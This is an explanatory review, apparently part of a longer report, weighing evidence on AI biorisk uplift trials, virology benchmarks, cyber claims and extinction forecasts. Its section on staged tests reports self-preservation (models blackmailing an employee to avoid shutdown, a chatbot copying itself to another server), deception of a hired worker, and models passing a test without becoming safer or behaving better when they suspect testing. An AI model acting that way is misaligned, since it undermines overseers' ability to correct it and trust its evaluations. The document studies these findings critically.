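Trials in which people only answer questions or write plans have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions from eight biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for scoring AI systems. Some participants had up to 13 hours for a single problem. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with AI also did better than experts without it on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

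This is strong evidence that AI helps novices answer difficult biology questions. But the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so a participant could do very well by submitting the model's answer without understanding it. Participants couldn't do this in a laboratory, where somebody has to carry out the steps by hand.

The study's design also had weaknesses. The ten participants without a scientific background answered most of the question sets, alternating between working with and without AI, so much of the evidence comes from very few people. Some participants found test questions posted online, so the team ended its work on one benchmark early.

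Still, the study casts doubt on how well the models' safeguards worked. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information from the models. RAND's teams had more difficulty with the models of 2023.

Anthropic has tested its own models several times. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2024 trial in which 30 experts got no significant uplift from Claude 3, and a wet-lab trial with eight people that also found none. But in a 2025 planning trial, participants did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as well with the smaller Sonnet 4. Each group had only eight to ten people. According to Zhang and colleagues, the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

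Anthropic's later trials used biologists with doctorates. Opus 4.5 raised their scores on a virus-reconstruction task 1.97-fold. In a further trial, described in the 2026 safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 and those with only the internet scored 0.37. The difference was statistically significant, but even the best plans were not fully viable. These are the most worrying results for people who already have some skill, and they are much better evidence than Anthropic's 150 hours of red teaming in 2023. However, they come from the company that sells the models, and they measure written plans.

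A much larger company trial found no comparable effect in biology. To test an unreleased model, Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, had 527 people with a little scientific training plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. In the biological part, 90 people planned without the model and 49 with it, and half of the 90 later revised their plans with its help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI. Gupta and colleagues found material uplift for radiological weapons but not in biology. Amazon added safeguards against this and retested the model.

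"Material" uplift meant an improvement that was statistically significant after correction and covered at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. This strict rule makes false alarms rare but real effects easier to miss, a trade-off OpenAI had warned about. Amazon's result therefore rules out less than its size suggests. The paper also describes OpenAI's 2024 study inconsistently, correctly listing it as a randomised trial in a table but saying in the text that it had no control group.

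The most recent of these trials, from November 2026, compared two AI models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the trial, in which twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam, the company's first open-weight model, and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Experts had drawn up a scoring scheme with 14 elements that a workable plan should contain.

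The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but these averages are misleading. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but it had no internet-only group and so could not measure uplift directly. Its reasoning still has some merit, because if nearly everyone with AI scores zero, AI cannot have raised the typical score by much. The person who scored 56 is harder to dismiss, because one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, and somebody worried about terrorism cares more about the few who succeed than about the typical participant.

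Beam's low scores may also partly reflect its training to refuse dangerous requests. In a separate test, Beam refused about 65% of high-risk biological prompts, while Kimi K3 refused fewer than 36%. These refusals are less reassuring in an open-weight model than in a closed one, because users can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing.

### Why the estimates cannot be compared

In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) warn against comparing these estimates directly, because the studies range from written tests to laboratory work. The rise from no effect in early 2024 to a fourfold effect in 2026 may therefore not be a real trend.

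The clearest example is the gap between Zhang and colleagues' 4.16 and Hong and colleagues' 1.42. Both teams tested novices using models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so progress in AI cannot explain much of the gap. Zhang and colleagues counted correct answers, while Hong and colleagues counted completed laboratory tasks.

Ratios also do not show the level at which people start. Rises from 2% to 8% and from 20% to 80% are both fourfold, but they have very different consequences. OpenAI's difference of 0.88 points out of 10 for accuracy cannot be converted into a probability that an attack would work, because nobody knows how the two are related.

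A gain on one part of a project also does not carry over directly to the whole. If a project has five stages, each with an independent 50% chance of success, the whole succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI makes one stage certain to succeed, that doubles to about 6%. If AI raises every stage to 60%, the whole succeeds about 8% of the time, so a modest gain at every stage can matter more than a large gain at one. It is uncertain whether real gains compound like this. Hong and colleagues' statistical model estimated the improvement across the three core tasks together at 1.32, slightly less than its estimate for a single typical task.

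The trials also differed in their participants, time limits and safeguards. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. They recommend that future trials separately measure how well people find information, plan, solve problems, do the physical work and recover from failure, and report the results for each level of expertise.

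### Two readings of the trials

Critics can fairly say that the warnings went further than the data supported. In 2023, Soice and colleagues predicted that language models would make pandemic agents accessible to untrained people. In a trial two years later, novices with better models, no safety classifiers and a fully equipped laboratory did no better at the core tasks than novices with a search engine. The trial took place around the start of the period covered by Amodei's forecast, and on this evidence, the models available that summer did not supply everything a novice lacked.

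*How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, takes the danger seriously but says the warnings "rest on limited evidence and theoretical problems". Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks to study. This makes it hard to know whether a lack of knowledge has prevented more.

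People who take the risk more seriously reply that the trials lag behind the technology. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out six months later. By then, as Transformer reported, OpenAI had described its newer GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, then its strongest model for biology. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their results as an estimate of the worst a frontier model could do.

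The lag limits what the 2025 trial can show about the models of late 2026, but it is not evidence that those models provide uplift. Reflection's trial used models from 2026, and most of its novices could not produce a plan that scored any points, though they had only five hours and no other source of information.

Some researchers also doubt that the need for hands-on skill is as large an obstacle as the wet-lab trials suggest. In an analysis described by Chan and colleagues, they found that current frontier models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. This is evidence about the quality of the advice, but it doesn't show whether a novice could follow it, which many of Active Site's participants had trouble doing.

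A stronger objection to the reassuring trials is that they tested the wrong people. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices. Transformer also reported that models generally speed up experts' research but often confuse beginners. The two published wet-lab trials described above that had internet-only groups, at Active Site and Los Alamos, used beginners. Anthropic's significant result came from biologists with doctorates, though they worked on paper and not in a lab. A disgruntled virologist using AI may be a more plausible danger than a novice, and trials of beginners provide little evidence about that risk.

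Each side can find a reason to dismiss almost any result that challenges its view. Laboratory trials take months, so people who are worried can call a reassuring one out of date by the time it appears, while sceptics can dismiss an alarming written test because it involved no laboratory work. An adversarial collaboration of the kind 1a3orn suggested could repeat the same laboratory tasks with newer models and more experienced participants. Active Site has already published tasks and success rates that others could use as a starting point, and Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of wet-lab trials for more capable models.

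## Test scores and staged demonstrations of dangerous behaviour

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so AI companies rely heavily on benchmark scores to judge new models. A high score on a biology benchmark is evidence of catastrophic risk only if the model worked out the answers instead of finding them online, the questions resemble the problems that stop attackers, and someone with bad intentions could act on the answers in a laboratory. If any of these conditions fails, a model can score very well and add little risk. A low score does not prove safety either, because a better prompt or further training may bring out abilities that the testers missed.

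### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in spring 2025. According to eWeek, it has 322 questions that combine text and images and cover the knowledge needed for practical work in a virology laboratory. AI Safety Newsletter's *An Expert Virology Benchmark* describes it as a test of troubleshooting, or working out why a complicated laboratory procedure has gone wrong.

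SecureBio was interested in tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up through practice and seldom write down. Sceptics had argued that an attacker would lack it and that a chatbot could not supply it. Older quizzes on biological facts could not settle this, and Transformer notes that the best models were already getting near-perfect scores on them in 2023.

On a virology test, virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, and it outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions matched to each one's speciality. SecureBio said in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that it had not expected to find that models had begun to overtake experts a year earlier. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on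 eight benchmarks, ten times each. The top score on the text-only part of the virology test more than quadrupled over that period.

Jasper Götting of SecureBio suggested to Transformer that people may call this knowledge tacit only because they need years of experience to connect so many scattered facts and keep them in mind. A language model can hold those facts without that experience, so if Götting is right, part of the barrier that sceptics relied on was a lack of information.

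But the test covers only diagnosis. Test-takers don't have to handle a sample, notice that something looks wrong or repeat a failed step. o3's score of 43.8% also means it got more than half the questions wrong, and a novice would struggle to tell which ones. The novices in Active Site's laboratory trial had access to o3 that same summer, and they completed the core tasks no more often than people without AI.

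Whether a model "beats the experts" also depends on the test. In July 2025 OpenAI published a system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks. All the models it compared beat the average human score of 40% on 350 virology questions from SecureBio. On 108 questions about errors in common laboratory procedures, they all scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates. An earlier OpenAI document had given o3 a score of 43% on those 108 questions, but o3 fell below the median after OpenAI did more to keep leaked answers from inflating the result.

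### Precautions without proof

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it put the model under stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include more than 100 security measures, mainly against theft of the model, and filters that block a narrow class of questions about weapons. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them. Its policy requires such safeguards when a model reaches a set level of capability, or when the company has not established that the model is far enough below that level.

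Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, its label for a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The company said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model had reached this level, but reasoned that its earlier models had been close and that several small improvements could add up to a large one. According to Fortune (2025), Boaz Barak of OpenAI said the company could not "say for sure" that a novice could cause such harm with the model, but that releasing it without safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

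The evidence behind OpenAI's decision was mixed. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests, and rated its success at their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would be most useful to graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They also found wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. Another group of experts found that it gave no significant help in designing new biological threats.

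A company that cannot rule out a danger has not necessarily shown that the danger exists. Suppose it would worry if a model doubled a novice's chance of success. It cannot rule that out if the largest plausible effect is a doubling or more, but it has shown the danger only if the smallest plausible effect is also that large. Active Site's trial, for example, did not show any benefit, but its results could not rule out a doubling.

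A smaller trial would have made a doubling even harder to rule out. Under a rule like Anthropic's, a company may therefore add safeguards because its tests are poor rather than because its model is dangerous. That can still be sensible, but readers may mistake an ASL-3 or "High" label for a finding that the model is dangerous.

Anthropic used firmer wording in February 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.6 with ASL-3 safeguards "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities", according to Transformer. But it was still "not sure" how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world. Partial success in a test can also be misleading. One of Anthropic's tasks had two requirements, and every model could meet one or the other, but none could reliably meet both.

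Outsiders also have trouble comparing the companies' labels. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) complain in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that companies have set their thresholds "in an ad hoc manner" and often rely on private tests, so nobody else can verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### From a test result to a number of deaths

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to work out what a test result would mean for the public. The report comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had also published the paper that 1a3orn audited. Righetti consulted people with very different views, including Rocco Casagrande and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, though they did not necessarily endorse the result.

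The report covers one threat, an individual or very small group that engineers a virus to start an epidemic. It describes a hypothetical future AI system that has passed two tests. In a randomised trial, the system has enabled an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza. A panel of experts has also judged attack plans made with its help to be satisfactory.

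Righetti then estimates how many people there are of each type, what share of them could make such a virus, what share would be stopped anyway, and what share would try in a given year. These are the main figures:

| | Biologists with a laboratory PhD | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make the virus now | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
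| Able to with the AI system | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try each year, now | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try each year, with the AI system | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

The third row adds the test result. The number of graduates able to make the virus rises from 200,000 to 2.2 million, and the share who would try doubles, so the risk from graduates grows 22-fold. The risk from trained biologists only doubles. Righetti gives each attack about a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, with a central estimate of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic.

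Overall, the chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% a year to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. (Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750, not 2,000, probably because Righetti's results come from simulations over the whole range of each estimate.) The expected deaths are an average over about 99 years in 100 with no such epidemic and one year in which millions might die.

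Righetti's 90% range for the annual chance with AI is wide, from 0.15% to about 13%, a factor of 85. Eleven outside experts and forecasters who reviewed the work gave a somewhat lower central estimate, 0.6%. All these figures apply only if nobody adds further safeguards.

The calculation is useful mainly because people can see from it what they disagree about. A critic who thinks a tenth as many people would attempt an attack can divide the answer by ten. Someone who thinks the AI system would help only trained biologists can leave the other two columns unchanged. Neither could make such an adjustment to a warning that AI "could" help terrorists.

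However, the calculation assumes a trial result that nobody has yet reported, and there is no agreed way to convert a score on the virology test into such a result. A rise of ten percentage points would be just inside the range that Active Site's data left plausible, but Active Site's participants were novices, not a sample of science graduates. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion and concludes that they would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI's financial threshold is hundreds of billions, so that conclusion depends on the number of deaths.

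Anterola and colleagues use the same basic method, multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm from each success. They give illustrative figures for cyberattacks but don't set a numerical limit for biology, because they consider the evidence too thin.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

Some people worry more about models that act against their users than about terrorists. Researchers look for such behaviour by inventing situations that might provoke it. In the best-known example, which Anthropic published in June 2025, a model played an assistant with access to a fictional company's email. It could learn from the emails that an employee who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes blackmailed the employee to avoid the shutdown.

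Stories about staged AI tests spread easily. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a lecture in London in July 2025 at which Geoffrey Hinton told the audience about a chatbot that learned it would be replaced and copied itself to another server. "This has already happened," Hinton said. It happened in a test that researchers had set up.

That month, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticised the whole field of research on AI "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend. The researchers, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compared this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

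The ape research had also looked convincing at first. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to prove that apes could learn language, recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they wanted to see. Nim's longest sequence, at 16 signs, was a repeated request for an orange.

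Summerfield and colleagues saw the same reliance on anecdote in AI research. In one often-repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing for the model.

Many of the studies also had no proper control condition. In one, researchers reported how often models cheated at chess, but they counted unexpected moves as cheating, and these might have been bad moves. In several others, a model received two conflicting instructions and sometimes followed the more alarming one. Summerfield and colleagues pointed out that a model told to recommend one dessert, and then told that another was better, might waver in the same way without causing alarm.

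Critics thought Anthropic's blackmail scenario showed that models can behave unethically, but revealed little about how often they would do so in ordinary use, because Anthropic had closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure. They also objected to wording that attributes beliefs and wishes to a model, and counted 137 uses of "pretending" or related words in a single paper.

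Summerfield and colleagues added that most of these papers came from a small, close-knit group of researchers. The House Science Committee's leaders had made a similar complaint in 2023, when they called AI safety findings "often self-referential". Summerfield and colleagues wanted better experiments because they took the danger seriously, and they praised an Anthropic study that changed one detail of a scenario and compared the results. They wrote that the research already interested policymakers but gave no example of a legislator who had relied on it.

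### Replies from researchers

People who build such scenarios accepted much of the criticism, especially about controls. Their main defence is that demonstrations can serve different purposes. Measuring how often a model will misbehave requires a control condition, because it is easy to make a model do almost anything by telling it to. But if a developer says that its model never blackmails people, a single case disproves this. Anthropic had also said openly that the scenario was a stress test and did not represent normal use.

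This is a good defence of the experiment, though not of everything people have concluded from it. One case of blackmail disproves the claim that it never happens, but gives no reason to think the true rate is high. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-author of the paper *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, was more cautious in a talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*. He said current models "don't really" pursue coherent goals across different situations, and that researchers test for simpler covert actions as a substitute.

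The researchers conceded less about wording. They argued that nobody can define deception without mentioning beliefs, since a deceiver tries to make someone believe something false. They also said that if a model is playing a character, it makes sense to describe what the character wants, because users mostly deal with it.

An experiment suggests that human-like language about AI matters less than critics fear. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people articles about AI written with or without human-like language. They analysed 815 responses, including 97 from people who instead read about the dangers of AI. The human-like language made little or no difference to people's views. Those who read about the dangers were more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. However, the articles in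 the main comparison were neutral explanations, and a word like "blackmail" is hard to separate from the content of a story.

The best reply came from further experiments. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's models had resorted to blackmail. They concluded that the company's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations and had not prepared the models to act on their own with tools such as email. Faced with the blackmail scenario, a model treated it as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI systems often do in fiction.

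They supported this explanation with the kind of comparisons Summerfield and colleagues had asked for. In one scenario, a model misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Further training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The critics had compared models to actors playing villains, and this explanation is partly consistent with that comparison. But an AI system playing a villain could still do harm if it had access to somebody's real email.

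Kutasov and colleagues also found that a model can pass the test without becoming much safer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on similar scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored zero on the test. Haiku 4.5 was also trained on such scenarios, so its score is weaker evidence of safety than the scores of later models, which were not. Results are harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested, because it may behave better than it otherwise would or play along with an obviously fictional plot.

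Reports from ordinary use can avoid some of the problems with tests and staged demonstrations. Common Dreams described a 2026 study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which found a steep rise over six months in chatbots lying to users and otherwise "scheming" against them. But a rise in reports is hard to interpret without knowing how much chatbot use grew over the same period.

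### Checking a claim about hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at hacking that only selected organisations would get access, to help them secure their software. Sceptics suspected hype. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whose explanatory video about the model drew accusations of alarmism, wrote in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50" on the question.

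Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) examined the public evidence. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguished finding a flaw in software from exploiting it, which means turning it into a working attack. Anthropic had mentioned the two abilities together.

Anthropic was right about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were about equal because they looked at results from an early version of Mythos, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

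Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But people were also searching much harder, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use of its models. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program, had tried several AI tools before Mythos. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. But curl is only one program and is unusually well checked, so this result does not show that Mythos would add little elsewhere. Epoch thought the model's practical advantage probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

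Government testers at the AI Security Institute also reported significant progress on simulated attacks with many steps in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But they could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as Quinn noted in a report on the tests.

Epoch concluded that the claims were not just hype, and that wide access to such models would force companies to repair flaws much faster. It did not settle how much better Mythos was than older models at finding flaws on a fixed budget. Testing that would require giving an older model the same code and budget, a comparison much like the control groups that the biology studies of 2023 lacked.

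## Extinction probabilities and other personal estimates

Nobody can check a claim about human extinction the way Epoch could check Anthropic's claims about hacking, against benchmarks and records of software flaws, so people who want a figure mostly ask experts. Such a figure is usually called p(doom), a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. Estimates cover almost the whole possible range. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers it effectively zero.

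### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In a July 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argued against basing policy on these numbers. SB 1047 was then before the California Assembly, and a few weeks later Lofgren cited the paper on open-weight models of which Kapoor was lead author. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, but argued that a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons, and that people can reasonably reject a forecaster's hunch.

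Narayanan and Kapoor looked for anything that might persuade a sceptic to accept a particular probability of extinction, starting with records of past events. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and such a set of similar past events is called a reference class. For AI, forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

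Even a large set of records is little help in estimating the probability of an event far outside its range. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal took a trend that researchers had fitted to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and extended it to an attack that kills everyone on Earth, which gave a probability of 3 in a billion over 50 years. But the trend held only over a thousandfold range of death tolls, and titotal extended it about ten million times further. A slight bend in the trend line could make the estimate a thousand times smaller.

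A reliable theory can make up for missing records. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can calculate how often large ones should happen. They can also use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory for AI, because the risk depends on future inventions and on how governments respond.

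That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a good record, the usual reason for trusting that judgement, is weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. They imagined one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second forecaster is wrong about only one question in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point. Showing which forecaster was better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring method and about a trillion under another.

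Their conclusion that nobody could ever detect such overestimates is too strong, because the result depends on the mix of questions. Suppose the questions are all about very rare events. Someone who gives 1% to each of 300 independent events should expect about three of them to happen. If those estimates are right, the chance that none happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A few hundred such questions could therefore expose a forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million. The objection still holds in one respect, because it would be unclear whether skill at judging other rare events carries over to AI.

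Narayanan and Kapoor also suspected that the estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They added that scoring methods encourage unsure forecasters to answer from the upper end of their range. This argument is weaker, because such an answer can be correct. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should give the average, about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure and 5,000 times the lower one.

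### Surveys of AI researchers

Much of the debate relies on *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey by the research group AI Impacts. In October 2023 the team wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues in 2022, and offered most of them $50 to take part. It received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

Respondents received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", chosen at random:

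| Cause in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The first two rows are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Different people answered the two questions, but the groups were large enough that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The second question describes a more specific danger, which may have made it easier to imagine.

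Wording can matter far more than that. titotal quotes a study in which 912 college graduates gave a median of 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. In a follow-up, researchers first mentioned some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. Whatever the true figure, at least one of those medians is wrong by a factor of more than 700. Grace and colleagues acknowledged this problem, though they thought AI researchers' training might make them less susceptible.

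Critics have concentrated on the response rate. When Grace (2024) announced the results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader objected that researchers unworried about AI might have ignored the survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, answers that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so worried specialists were not responsible for that figure.

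This is a good answer to the complaint about bias, but if people who have hardly thought about a subject give the same median as everyone else, the median may not reflect much expertise. titotal describes a "humility bias" that could explain why the medians match. The scientific estimate of the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years is about 0.007%, but a person who knows nothing about volcanoes may say 5% because being 99% sure of anything would feel arrogant.

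The survey is better evidence of what researchers think than of what will happen. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, although 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. AI Impacts points out that these answers refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

Estimates also vary widely with who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard event on the subject gave an average of 50.5% before it began, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers asked nearly the same question two years earlier. The audience had chosen to attend, and AI had advanced between the surveys.

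### The forecasting tournament and newer panels

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were either experts on particular risks or superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They spent months trying to persuade one another, with money as an incentive.

Narayanan and Kapoor considered it the best exercise of its kind and used its results to argue against such forecasts. The AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. Few people changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a follow-up with 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group put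 the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work.

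| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if things continued as usual. But a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and the risks included inequality, unemployment and environmental harm.

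Even so, the two studies are hard to reconcile. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be over 85%. Yet the experts on the institute's panel gave no more than a one-in-four chance, by 2031, of a much smaller disaster, a single event caused by AI with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Both groups could be right only if the 18 risks overlap heavily or much of the predicted harm is gradual. A legislator who saw only one of the studies would get a very different impression depending on which one it was.

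### Where officials and campaigners used the numbers

The two committee analyses of SB 1047 gave no odds of extinction, but Senator Wiener cited a survey in his press release after the veto. He reported that 73% of respondents were concerned about AI in the hands of dangerous groups, which matches a result in the AI Impacts survey. That result measures concern, not probability. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have thought the scenario was likely, or only that it would be disastrous if it happened. A larger share, 86%, had the same level of concern about false information, one of the harms that Lofgren had accused the bill of neglecting.

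Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, is the clearest example of an official with a p(doom). She gave 15% and called this optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor cite her to show that people attach very different meanings to the same figure. They write that 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic. Khan was a regulator, not a legislator, and they do not connect her estimate to any decision she made.

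Campaigners have used the estimates more directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, refers to a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe. In support, it cites Bengio's estimate of 20%, Amodei's of 10–25%, and the 38% of surveyed researchers who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. But 38% is a minority, and the passage omits the larger share who thought good outcomes more likely than bad.

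Narayanan and Kapoor think that most such estimates show only that some experts are worried, which a signed statement can show without numbers. This is a fair description of the treaty proposal. But numbers can also show disagreement that a statement would not show. In the tournament results, the two groups' medians differ by a factor of about eight.

### Forecasts of an AI-assisted epidemic

Biological risk is easier to forecast than extinction because researchers can measure parts of it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimated 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities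 Test.

Most participants did not expect that to happen until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

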